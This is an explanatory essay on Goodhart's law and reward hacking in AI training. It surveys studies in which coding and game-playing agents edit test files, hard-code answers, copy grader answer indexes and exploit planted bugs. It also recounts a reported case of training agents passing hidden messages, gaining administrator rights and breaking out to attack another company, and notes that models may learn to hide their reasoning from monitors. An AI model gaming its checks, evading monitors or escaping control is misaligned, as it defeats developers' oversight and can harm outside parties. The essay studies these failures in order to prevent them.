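A gap between proxy and goal can exist even when nobody made a mistake, so the label "source of error" should identify the gap without implying blame. A designer may use the best camera available, choose the right reward and keep the robot away from the counter. If the camera still has some random error, the winning robot will probably be a little worse than its score indicates, as with any inexact metric. The camera's error is the source of this failure, since a better camera would reduce it, but the designer did nothing wrong.

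*Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), a post by Manheim, makes the narrower claim that regressional Goodhart is unavoidable when someone optimizes without constraint on a fixed metric that correlates imperfectly with the goal. A designer can change two of these conditions by limiting the optimization or by revising the metric along the way. A designer who compares a million robots when they should have stopped at ten has optimized too much. That decision is part of the setup, but it doesn't fit any of the three sources of error, which are observation limits, reward design errors and environment access.

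Whether causal Goodhart requires a mistake of understanding is more disputed. Manheim and Garrabrant's windmill example involves no misunderstanding, but later in the paper they attribute causal effects to mistaken or missing understanding or to a lack of foresight. Manheim's post calls causal Goodhart "always a mistake of understanding". His example is a regulator who removes birds because they eat crops and doesn't consider that they also eat other pests.

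An example with invented numbers helps reconcile these statements. Suppose measurements on an empty site suggest that a windmill there would produce 10 units of power, but each windmill built reduces the output of every windmill, including itself, by 1 unit. A developer who knows this builds five windmills, which produce 5 units each and 25 in total, the most the site can produce. A developer who relies on the original measurements builds nine, which produce 1 unit each and 9 in total.

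The original measurements are out of date in both cases. If a Goodhart effect is a collapse in the relation between proxy and goal, both developers caused one, the first without making a mistake. But Mateusz counts something as a Goodhart failure only if the result disappoints and the person then sees that a different intervention would have been better. By that standard, only the second developer failed. The first developer didn't have a proxy failure in the ordinary sense either, because the windmills served the goal as well as expected. So a causal effect doesn't require a mistake, but a disappointing result usually involves a false or missing belief.

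Such a belief is not always the designer's fault. Mateusz distinguishes learning something wrong from learning something right that later becomes outdated. If the office gets a glossy floor after the designer has tested the camera, glare may hide dirt that the camera used to detect. The source of error is an observation limit that no inspection during the test could have found.

Sometimes no single setup is at fault. Manheim calls it "accidental steering" when several agents together push a system into a state that none of them would have caused alone. For example, three companies might share a building, each with a robot that releases 4 units of bleach fumes. If the air is safe up to 10 units, each company can test its robot alone and correctly find it safe, but together the robots release 12. The mechanism is extremal, because using more bleach stops being better once the total fumes exceed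 the limit.

In a real example from Manheim, two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an unremarkable biology book cost tens of millions of dollars. Each seller could have set a maximum price, so one could call its absence a reward design error. But someone inspecting either program alone would have had little reason to expect the result. To classify such failures by source, researchers would have to examine the connections between setups as well as each setup.

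## What does knowing the source help researchers to find and fix?

When the fault does lie in a single setup, a developer who knows its source knows what to repair and who should repair it. For example, a developer might reward a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, for passing automated tests. The goal is working code, and the proxy is the share of tests passed. The agent might get excellent scores while its programs keep failing when people use them.

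If the tests cover too little, the remedy is a better test. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, describe an early automatic programming system that had to sort a list and returned an empty one, because the checker looked only at whether the output was in order. A test that also counted the items would have caught this. If the tests are thorough but the grader sees only the final output, it can't distinguish an answer the agent worked out from one it copied, so someone has to inspect the work as well. If the agent can edit the test files, the developer should make them read-only.

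| Source of error | Fault in the coding setup | Repair | Likely owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward design error | The tests cover too little | Write better tests | The people who write the tests |
| Observation limit | The grader sees only the final output | Inspect the code and the log of the agent's actions | The team that runs the grading |
| Environment access | The agent can edit the test files | Make the files read-only | The engineers who run the sandbox, the closed-off system in which the agent works |

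One repair can't replace another, because an agent with write access could overwrite even better tests, and an empty list could still pass weak tests stored in read-only files. The label matters less than the repair. Tests that cover only a few inputs could also count as an observation limit, since they show little of the program's behaviour, but the same people would still have to write more of them.

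Sources are also fairly easy to check. File permissions show whether the agent could change a test, and a log shows whether it did. By contrast, *EvalSafetyGap* cautions that assigning a failure to one of the Goodhart categories requires evidence of how the divergence came about, not just a symptom.

### Three detectors compared

Gabor and colleagues built a setup with all three faults. They took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a public collection of programming contest problems, and gave each agent a folder with the problem, a file for its solution, some test cases and the script that runs them. The agent could edit everything in the folder. The researchers held back 30% of the test cases, up to ten per problem, without telling the agent.

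They then compared three ways of detecting reward hacking, which correspond roughly to the three faults. Held-out tests check whether a program works beyond the cases the agent could see. A language model judge reads the agent's code instead of relying on its test results. The third detector flags submissions in which the agent changed or deleted a test file. People reviewed the submissions that any of the three flagged.

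Three commercial agents, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, produced 14 submissions that passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were reward hacks, three were heuristics (shortcuts that handle many inputs without solving the general problem), and four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Another three heuristics, all from Anthropic's Claude Code, passed the held-out tests. Those tests came from the same collection as the visible ones, so they could easily miss the same errors.

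EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a similar problem in training experiments, where many programs that looked like hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the limited tests missed. It is often hard to judge whether an agent meant to cheat, but the developer needs better tests either way.

The judges did better. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed none of the known cases of reward hacking, and two other models made no errors. But the 308 submissions used to compare judges included only 12 known cases, and people did not review most of the submissions that no detector had flagged. Contest programs are also short. Gabor and colleagues note that METR's model judge had a false positive rate of 4.6% on more complex tasks, compared with 1% for GPT-5 in their own study.

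The file alarm mostly caught harmless behaviour. Google's agent deleted the test script in 3.4% of its runs on problems with sound tests, apparently to tidy up, and only after a correct program had passed. It altered the script once, but its program also passed the original script. All three agents could have rewritten their tests, but none got a wrong program accepted that way.

Faulty tests in nine of the problems had a much larger effect. Some accepted only one of several correct answers, and others broke the problem's own rules. The three agents hard-coded answers (wrote the expected outputs into the program) in 9 of 27 attempts on these problems, compared with 4 of 435 on the other 145. Making files read-only would not have helped an honest agent pass an impossible test. Researchers can report the faults to the maintainers of the problem collection, who could correct the tests for everyone.

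### Isolation and careful engineering

For *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, whose comparison of two DeepSeek models came up earlier, Kunvar Thaman tested 13 models on longer tasks, such as cleaning data and training a model on it, or tracing a fault through server logs. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The standard setup imitated common practice, with grading scripts and related files in the folder where the agent worked. Thaman then added four defences, first one at a time and then all together:

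| Defence | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random changes to file names or intermediate results | 5.2% |
| Fewer files within the agent's reach | 4.1% |
| Checks that the agent carried out each step | 4.4% |
| Grading outside the sandbox, with protected files and strict rules for the format of answers | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The agents succeeded 83.2% of the time without the defences and 82.8% with all four, so they could still complete the task honestly. This matters because making the task impossible would also stop all exploits.

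In the log-tracing task, for example, the grader's index of answers was in a folder next to the task files. OpenAI's model o3 found the index and copied the answers in two steps, whereas solving the task as intended took about eight. After Thaman hid the folder from the agent, o3 solved the task without copying.

No single defence halved the exploit rate. If each had removed the same share of exploits in combination as it did alone, the combined rate would have been about 1.3%, slightly worse than the actual 0.8%. One plausible reason is that an agent blocked from one route can still take another. The experiment can't show how much each source contributed, because the defences don't match the sources one to one. The strongest defence, for example, combined protected files, which limit environment access, with strict answer formats, which correct a weakness in how the grader awards credit.

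Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, separated two gaps more cleanly. Their agents trained small machine learning models and reported a test score. An agent could cheat by changing the code that computed the score or by training on the test data. The researchers first ran scripted attacks on both gaps, with 120 runs per condition for each of two language models:

| Protection | Attacks on the scoring code | Attacks through the test data |
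|---|---|---|
| None | 100% succeeded | 100% succeeded |
| Trusted copy of the scoring code | 0% | 100% |
| No access to test data during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Both gaps are forms of environment access, but closing one left the other open. A developer therefore needs to know which file is exposed as well as the general source of error.

The researchers also let agents work without a script or any instruction to cheat. These agents tried to change the scoring code in half of the runs and never opened the test data, so a developer with time for only one repair should have started with the scoring code. The trusted copy stopped all of this cheating but increased the median running time by 25–31%.

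### Planting a known flaw

In all these studies, researchers had to work out afterwards what an agent had done. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted the flaws themselves and automatically recorded whether an agent used them, so they knew the source from the start. They added a simulated file system to 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. In some games, the file system contained the solution. In others, it contained the game's source code with a bug, such as one that allowed a large disk on a smaller one in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In two-player games, an agent could find a file with its opponent's instructions or one that let it add text to what the opponent read.

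Twelve models played each game in five runs of three games. The hack rate is the share of runs in which a model used the flaw at least once:

| Planted flaw | Average hack rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| File with the solution | 12.7% | 0% (three models) | 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| Bug in the game | 34.8% | 8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% (Qwen3.6-Plus) |
| Opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% (five models) | 60% (GLM-5.1) |
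| Text added to the opponent's view | 3.8% | 0% (seven models) | 31.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Models differed in which flaws they exploited. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited a bug in 28% of runs, so a developer using it would gain more from correcting the games' code than from hiding the answers better. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the fewest bugs and interfered with its opponent the most. Researchers who test a model with one kind of flaw therefore learn little about how it will respond to another kind.

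The method can miss flaws that nobody planted, including bugs already in the original game. It also counts every use of a planted flaw, even if an agent opened a file out of curiosity or played too poorly to notice that it had broken a rule.

Roth and colleagues also tried to prevent hacking by instruction. In tests with five models and three of the games, hack rates fell when they told the models to follow the rules and fell further when they explicitly forbade hacking, but did not reach zero. Instructions had even less effect in *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark with shortcuts planted in machine learning tasks. There, 57.1% of runs by seven agents counted as reward hacking, and prompts that stressed valid methods lowered this by only 6.2 percentage points.

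*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces figures from METR's 2025 tests that support the same conclusion. Agents hacked in 80% of attempts with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat, and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison with Thaman's defences. Still, an instruction relies on the agent to ignore a flaw that a repair would remove.

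### When agents find another route

In an overview that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in September 2026, Rogero concludes that researchers generally agree on the value of making tests and environments harder to exploit, but that nobody has found a remedy that stays reliable as AI systems rapidly become more capable. When one exploit is blocked, agents often look for another. For example, when the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, their agents tried other commands to get around the block.

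A more serious case occurred at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. According to Rogero, agents in training used an internal software management system to pass messages to each other for over two months, and eventually gained administrator rights. OpenAI noticed when the system crashed in early July. It withdrew the rights, patched the flaws the agents had used and continued the training. Within days the agents found a new way to communicate through the same system, and shortly afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had correctly identified the source as environment access and had fixed every access problem it knew about.

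Repairs to an observation limit can leave some exploits undetected. A developer who can't judge a program by its output can read the agent's written reasoning. Thaman found an explicit justification for the exploit in 72% of cases where the model's reasoning was visible, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning would miss the other 28%. If developers also use the monitor's verdict as part of the reward, the monitor becomes part of the proxy, with its own observation limit, and Rogero warns that models can then learn to disguise their reasoning while they continue to hack.

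The source of a flaw also doesn't determine how often agents will exploit it. Thaman made the tasks harder without changing the available exploits, so that a typical honest solution took 23 steps instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, for example from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be reliable by itself, but the pattern across models is clear. A developer who finds a flaw should repair it even if no agent exploits it on easy tasks.

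### Why repairs cannot make a proxy safe

Even a developer who could find every flaw would face a mathematical limit. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if it never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the goal. A trivial proxy, which gives every policy the same score, meets this standard but can't guide anything. An equivalent proxy, which ranks all policies exactly as the goal does, also meets it. Skalse and colleagues prove that every other proxy is hackable if the goal is not trivial and the agent can choose from all stochastic policies, which are policies that may pick their actions at random.

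Their house-cleaning robot shows why. The proxy that leaves out the kitchen is safe if the robot must either always or never clean a given room, but that changes once the robot can act at random. Compare two policies, with one point for each room that counts:

| Policy | Average proxy score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic and nothing else | 1 | 1 |
| Always clean the kitchen, and clean the attic half the time | 0.5 | 1.5 |

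The proxy favours the first policy and the goal favours the second, so the proxy is hackable.

The general proof relies on a policy's average score being a weighted sum. For the robot, this means multiplying how often it cleans each room by the points for that room, then adding the results. Suppose it cleans every room half the time, then changes to cleaning the attic 60% of the time and the kitchen 30%. The proxy score rises by 0.1 and the true score falls by 0.1. Whenever the proxy and the goal weigh the rooms in different proportions, some small shift raises one score and lowers the other. A robot that must clean each room always or never has only eight policies, so it can't make small shifts.

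The theorem still holds if the agent is restricted to policies that score close to the best possible, or to policies that are almost free of randomness. It also doesn't depend on how the environment responds to the agent's actions, so it still applies after a developer has locked the test files. Stochastic policies are the relevant case for coding agents because language models normally choose their words partly at random.

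The situation is better when an agent has only a finite list of policies. A second theorem by Skalse and colleagues states that if at least two of the policies behave differently, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition, because two differing policies are not always enough. For example, a robot might have only two policies, cleaning the attic and doing nothing. The policies differ, but any proxy is equivalent to the goal if it ranks them correctly, hackable if it ranks them the wrong way round, and trivial if it gives them the same score.

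The corrected theorem requires that the policies not all lie on one line when plotted by how often each takes each action in each situation. Two points always lie on a line, so the new condition excludes the attic robot. The 2026 paper calls the correction minor. It also derives the first theorem by a different method, so the limit on stochastic policies still holds.

Repairing sources one by one therefore produces an unhackable proxy only if the repairs eventually make it rank every policy as the goal does. A finite set of tests is unlikely to achieve this for a large program. But Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked in practice, because training may never reach the harmful policy.

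The theorem also doesn't measure how much harm a wrong ranking does. Suppose the designer notices the missing kitchen and gives 0.9 points for it, slightly less than its true value. The proxy is still hackable, but the possible loss is smaller. Before the repair, a policy with a higher proxy score could leave the house worse off by almost one room on average. After it, the loss is always less than a tenth of a room. Better tests for a coding agent can similarly reduce the possible damage, but never remove it. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must address the remaining risk by restricting which policies the agent can adopt, limiting how hard it optimizes, or no longer relying on reward.

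## What does knowing the mechanism help researchers to predict and prevent?

Limiting how hard an agent optimizes helps only if harder optimization makes the failure worse, which depends on the mechanism of divergence. Other general remedies also work only on some mechanisms. For example, capping the reward can deter a robot from chasing rare jackpots but not from closing its eyes.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns 50 points for an ordinary day's work and 100 for a spotless office. It has found a bug in the scoring program that gives 10,000 points one time in a hundred and otherwise nothing. Exploiting the bug earns 100 points on average, twice as much as ordinary work. If the designer caps the reward at 100 points, this average drops to 1 point and the robot earns more by cleaning. But closing its eyes still earns 100 points every day. A lower cap wouldn't solve this, because the robot would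 then have no reason to turn a fairly clean office into a spotless one.

Amodei and colleagues note that a designer may have to cap the total reward, not just the reward at each step. The boat that circled in a lagoon collected many rewards of ordinary size, so a cap on each one would have changed nothing. A cap on the total would at least have prevented the boat from scoring more by circling than by racing well.

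Each Goodhart category suggests its own forecast and its own kind of remedy:

| Mechanism | Expected effect of more optimization | General remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The goal keeps rising, but by less than the proxy | More accurate measurements |
| Extremal | The goal rises, then levels off or falls | Stopping earlier, or gathering data on the new cases |
| Causal | The goal stops improving once the optimizer finds a way to change the measurement | Removing the means or the incentive to interfere |
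| Adversarial | It depends on the adversary and may change suddenly | Changing what the adversary stands to gain |

### An experiment with a known goal

Researchers usually can't measure the goal, so they can't tell when performance on it falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* avoided this problem by using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. A reward model is a network trained to predict which of two answers a person will prefer, and this one had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Gao, Schulman and Hilton used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

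They optimized answers against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself. They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one, in nats. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats when choosing from 1,000 answers and about 10 when choosing from 60,000.

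If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas describe the gold scores:

- For best-of-n, the gold score is d(α − βd).
- For reinforcement learning, it is d(α − β log d), except very close to the starting point.

The original model's average score is set to 0. The parameter α sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β sets how quickly the improvement wears off. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it reaches α²/(4β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. The score would return to 0 at d = 5, but that would take about 200 billion answers.

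With reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at a distance of d = e^(α/β − 1), which is very sensitive to β. If α is 1, halving β from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from 2.7 to 20 and raises the gold score there from 1.4 to 5.0.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions. One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a small proxy picked "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred, it picked a muddled answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge. A developer who looked at this question alone could conclude that optimization helped or that it hurt, depending on which sample sizes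 they compared.

### Reading mechanisms from the curve

Gao and colleagues link the two parameters to two Goodhart categories. The proxy's score rose roughly in proportion to d. If random error were the only problem, the gold score would also rise in proportion to d, but more slowly, so they interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and α as regressional Goodhart. They attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, and its scores for such answers are less reliable.

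Suppose the proxy's score is 1.5d, with α = 1 and β = 0.2 as before. On this interpretation, the gap between proxy and gold score has two parts, 0.5d and 0.2d²:

| Answers to choose from | Proxy score | Gold score | Regressional loss | Extremal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.78 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 2.85 | 1.18 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 1,400 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 4.74 | 1.16 | 1.58 | 2.00 |

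A developer who tested only small values of n would see mainly the regressional loss and could easily underestimate the other one.

The evidence for an extremal effect is the fall in the gold score. Independent errors cannot cause such a fall if both they and the goal are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues also prove this for a normally distributed goal with very small independent errors.

Best-of-n also helps to exclude a causal effect, because it only chooses among finished answers, so the fall still appears under Garrabrant's sampling test. Gao and colleagues use "causal" more broadly, to include cases where a proxy rewards length because informative answers tend to be long, although length itself adds nothing. They expect such effects to look regressional in their data, so the difference in slopes may combine two mechanisms.

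If the interpretation is right, it connects the mechanism to the source of error, here a reward design error in a learned reward. Larger reward models had a lower β, and in reinforcement learning their size hardly affected α. On that reading, a larger reward model reduced the extremal loss and left the regressional loss almost unchanged. The two losses were harder to separate in best-of-n, where α also changed with size. Using a larger language model to write the answers had no such effect. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same distance.

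Fresh feedback should also affect only the β term. Developers can divide the optimization into k rounds and train a new reward model on new comparisons before each round. Gao and colleagues calculate that this adds βd log k to the final gold score, assuming that α and β stay the same and that the distances covered in each round add up. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and a total distance of 7.4, the final gold score is 0 after one round, 2.6 after two and 5.1 after four. The α term doesn't change, so fresh feedback would not reduce regressional losses. Doubling the number of rounds always adds the same amount, so each extra round adds less than the one before. Wang and colleagues also emphasize this limit. Gao and colleagues derived the predicted gain from the fitted curve and did not test it.

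More comparisons also help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The attainable gain grew roughly with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A developer with 1,000 relevant comparisons would need about a trillion to double the attainable gain. The amount of optimization worth doing grows with the logarithm itself, so going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles it.

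Aouad and colleagues derived this law from a model in which answers have normally distributed quality and a developer chooses among them using noisy comparisons. The model has no region where the proxy's relation to the goal changes, yet the law accounts for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. A shortage of information, without any extremal effect, may therefore explain much of what a developer observes. It explains why gains level off, but not why a gold score would fall.

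### When noise alone makes the goal fall

Whether a falling curve indicates an extremal effect depends on the kind of errors the proxy makes. Suppose answers vary evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and a proxy measures them exactly, except that one answer in 10,000 gets a random bonus of 100 to 200 points regardless of its quality. Randomly chosen answers average 0.5 in quality. The best of 100 answers by proxy score averages about 0.985, because a bonus rarely occurs among so few. Among 100,000 answers, about ten have a bonus, and the answer with the largest bonus nearly always wins, so the average quality falls back to about 0.5.

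El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same shape when the goal has a limited range and the errors follow a power law, which makes enormous errors rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. As selection gets stricter, the average value of the goal first rises and then falls back to its level without selection. The errors are independent of the goal throughout, so noise alone is enough to produce this pattern.

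This case fits regressional Goodhart because selection favours large errors, and it fits extremal Goodhart because the usual relation between proxy and goal disappears at extreme scores. The shape of the curve isn't enough to choose between the two labels.

The kind of error also determines whether a penalty for KL divergence works as a safeguard. Developers often add this penalty during training to keep the model close to its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that it can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

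Suppose a language model writes a particular nonsense answer once in a million times, and the proxy mistakenly gives it 10,000 points. If training makes this answer appear once in a thousand times, the average proxy score rises by about 10 points, but the KL divergence rises by only 0.006 nats. The other 999 answers stay the same, so the average quality barely changes. When errors are heavy-tailed, there are always rarer and more overrated answers that can raise the score as much with less divergence. Some policies can therefore reach any proxy score with almost no divergence and no gain in quality. If errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, weakening the penalty on divergence lets performance on the goal rise without limit.

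Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings of text that the larger model would overrate. A language model that used the best string they found 1% of the time would have diverged by 13 nats and gained less than 0.03 points. They could not search every possible string, but they found no evidence that real reward models allow the large gains for little divergence described in the proof.

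That makes the fall in the 2022 experiment harder to explain, because light-tailed, independent errors should not cause a fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on the goal, so the answers the proxy overrated most also tended to be bad. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier-tailed errors than the models they tested.

An example from Kwa and colleagues shows that dependence between the error and the goal can do harm even when the error averages zero at every level of the goal. The goal G is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad cases, but for middling ones, with G between −1 and 1, it includes a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Keeping the cases where the proxy is at least 0 gives an average goal of 0.56. Raising the threshold to 1 increases the average to 0.74, but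 raising it to 4 lowers it to 0.32, because nearly all the remaining cases are middling ones with a large positive error. As the threshold rises further, the average climbs slowly towards 1, not towards 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the best of the middling cases need the smallest errors to pass. Independent errors would instead allow the average to rise without limit.

Errors with lighter tails can do more harm than errors with heavier tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors occur together with low values of the goal. At a high threshold m, the average value of the goal is roughly (1/m)^(b − 1), where a larger b means lighter tails. For m = 10, this is about 0.01 if b is 3 and 0.001 if b is 4, so the average is lower when the tails are lighter.

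A badly calibrated proxy may not make the chosen answers any worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy whose scores are always too high by the same amount. It ranks all answers correctly, so choosing from more of them cannot make the result systematically worse.

### Measuring twice

A second measurement can reveal more about the mechanism than the curve does. As one remedy for reward hacking, Amodei and colleagues suggest combining several rewards, such as different proxies for the same goal. Suppose four proxies have independent errors, each with the same standard deviation as the goal. Averaging them halves the standard deviation of the error, which raises the expected value of the goal at a score of 3 from 1.5 to 2.4.

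Averaging several proxies reduces regressional losses because independent errors partly cancel, but it doesn't remove an error that all the proxies share, such as having learned that longer answers are better. Amodei and colleagues warn that some bad behaviours may affect every reward function in a correlated way, and Gao and colleagues note that real reward models may be substantially correlated.

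A developer can use the difference as a test. If the winning answer scores much lower on an independent proxy, random error probably accounted for much of its first score. If several proxies give it a high score but a careful human judge disagrees, the proxies share a fault, and adding more of them won't help. The developer then needs data on the kind of answer the proxies overrated or, if an agent tampered with what they all measure, a way to prevent the tampering.

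### Caps, limits and hedges

Capping works best against heavy-tailed errors. With a cap of 100 points, making the nonsense answer appear once in a thousand times adds only 0.1 points to the average, instead of 10. Kwa and colleagues confirm that a bounded reward prevents this kind of failure, but the bound must apply to each answer's reward. Bounding only the average doesn't help, because a few extreme answers can still account for all of it while adding almost no divergence.

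Capping can also create a new source of error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose true goal, profit, is itself heavy-tailed. If its designer clips the reward, the agent has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. Clipping has worked better in Atari video games, where researchers commonly limit each change in score to between −1 and 1.

Other remedies, such as a KL penalty, limit the optimization and leave the reward as it is. In the 2022 experiment, the penalty made the gold score settle earlier, but at any given distance from the original model the score was no higher than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues compare the effect to stopping training early and caution that it may depend on the training settings.

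Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits selection. A quantilizer ranks the actions a trusted policy might take and picks at random from the top fraction, such as the top 10%, instead of taking the best. With a 10% cutoff, no behaviour can become more than ten times as common as it was under the trusted policy. If that policy shuts the robot's eyes in one episode out of 10,000, the quantilizer does so in at most one out of 1,000. This protection doesn't depend on the mechanism, but it requires the harmful behaviour to be rare to begin with. If the trusted policy shuts the robot's eyes in one episode out of 20, the quantilizer may do so in up to half of them.

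The designer still has to decide how strict the selection should be. As a rough guide for goals with a limited range and power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal, can be counterproductive. That fraction is about the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Much stricter selection is safe when the errors are normally distributed, so the designer has to know something about the errors before choosing the fraction.

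### A stopping rule for reinforcement learning

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) shows that the true reward can rise and then fall as optimization increases, even when the proxy contains no random error. This happened in 19.3% of the experiments. The researchers created thousands of small decision problems, such as finding a path through a grid, and trained agents on proxies at varying distances from the true reward.

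Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall geometrically. Suppose a robot has ten hours for cleaning an attic and a kitchen. The proxy gives 2 points for each hour in the attic and 1 for each hour in the kitchen, but the true values are the other way round. Training first increases both kinds of work in the ratio that raises the proxy fastest, two to one. When the ten hours run out, the proxy score is 16.7 and the true score is 13.3. Training can then raise the proxy only by moving hours from the kitchen to the attic. When the robot spends all its time in the attic, the proxy score is 20 and the true score has dropped to 10.

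The proxy and the goal agree while the robot has spare time and conflict once it reaches the limit. This resembles Garrabrant's extremal example, in which points lie inside a circle. The proxy also rises more slowly after the limit, and this slowdown could serve as a warning sign that doesn't require measuring the goal.

Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a stopping rule. They treat the proxy and the goal as directions and ask the designer for an upper limit θ on the angle between them. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times the gain it would make without constraints. In the cleaning example, the angle is about 37 degrees and its sine is 0.6, so the threshold is 0.6 × 2.24, or 1.34. The proxy gains 2.24 points per unit at first but only 0.71 after the hours run out, so training stops when the robot reaches its limit on hours.

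The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but agents lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule is pessimistic because it guards against a fall under every goal within the angle θ. If the true values in the cleaning example had matched the proxy, stopping would have lost 3.3 of the 20 available points with no benefit. And if the designer sets θ too low, performance on the true goal may fall as far as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend stopping early mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

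### Hedging at the moment of choice

Developers who use best-of-n can change the amount of optimization by changing n, without retraining anything. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose a method they call hedging. Developers measure the true quality of a sample of answers once, for example with a more expensive judge, and calculate the n at which another answer would bring no expected gain.

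Khalaf and colleagues also use a softer form of selection, which chooses each answer with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy score). For three answers with scores of 1, 2 and 3, λ = 0 gives each an equal chance, λ = 1 gives the top answer a 67% chance, and a very large λ almost always selects it. In one test, they made a proxy misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With a well-chosen λ, the true reward was about 10% higher than under ordinary best-of-n once there were about 50 answers to choose from.

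The method assumes that the true reward has at most one peak or one low point as n increases. Khalaf and colleagues state this as a theorem for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose answers are good if their proxy scores are between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. The answer with the highest proxy score is then good 40% of the time when n is 1, 61% when n is 3, 7% when n is 30, and 95% when n is 3,000. For best-of-n, the result does hold if true quality switches between rising and falling at most once as the proxy score rises. A developer therefore needs true scores for answers across the whole range of proxy scores, including the rare answers at the top.

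Hedging also can't fix a proxy that never helps. When the proxy consistently disagreed with the true reward in the experiments, the best choice was not to optimize at all. The same is true if the first thing a robot learns in training is that it can close its eyes, because there is no earlier, better stage at which to stop.

### When better evaluation may defeat itself

These limits and forecasts assume that the evaluation stays as good as it was when the developer tested it. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, by Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang, examines what happens when it doesn't. In the paper's Goodhart regime, where the evaluation is fixed, measuring more qualities helps, but this gets harder as agents use more tools, because tools can interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred tools form 4,950. If each tool and each pair can go wrong in its own way, a developer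 who can run only five checks per tool covers 50 of 55 possible faults with ten tools, but only 500 of 5,050 with a hundred.

Wang and Huang argue that a weak agent gains nothing from making its work harder to assess, since effort on the task still brings large returns. Those returns shrink as the agent becomes more capable, and beyond some threshold it gains more by weakening the evaluation, as in the Campbell regime. Suppose the developer of an agent past this threshold expands an evaluation from 50 checks to 60, and the agent responds with work so intricate that 15 checks no longer detect anything. That leaves 45 working checks, five fewer than before. Wang and Huang conjecture that just above the threshold, a more capable agent could leave its designer worse off than a less capable one.

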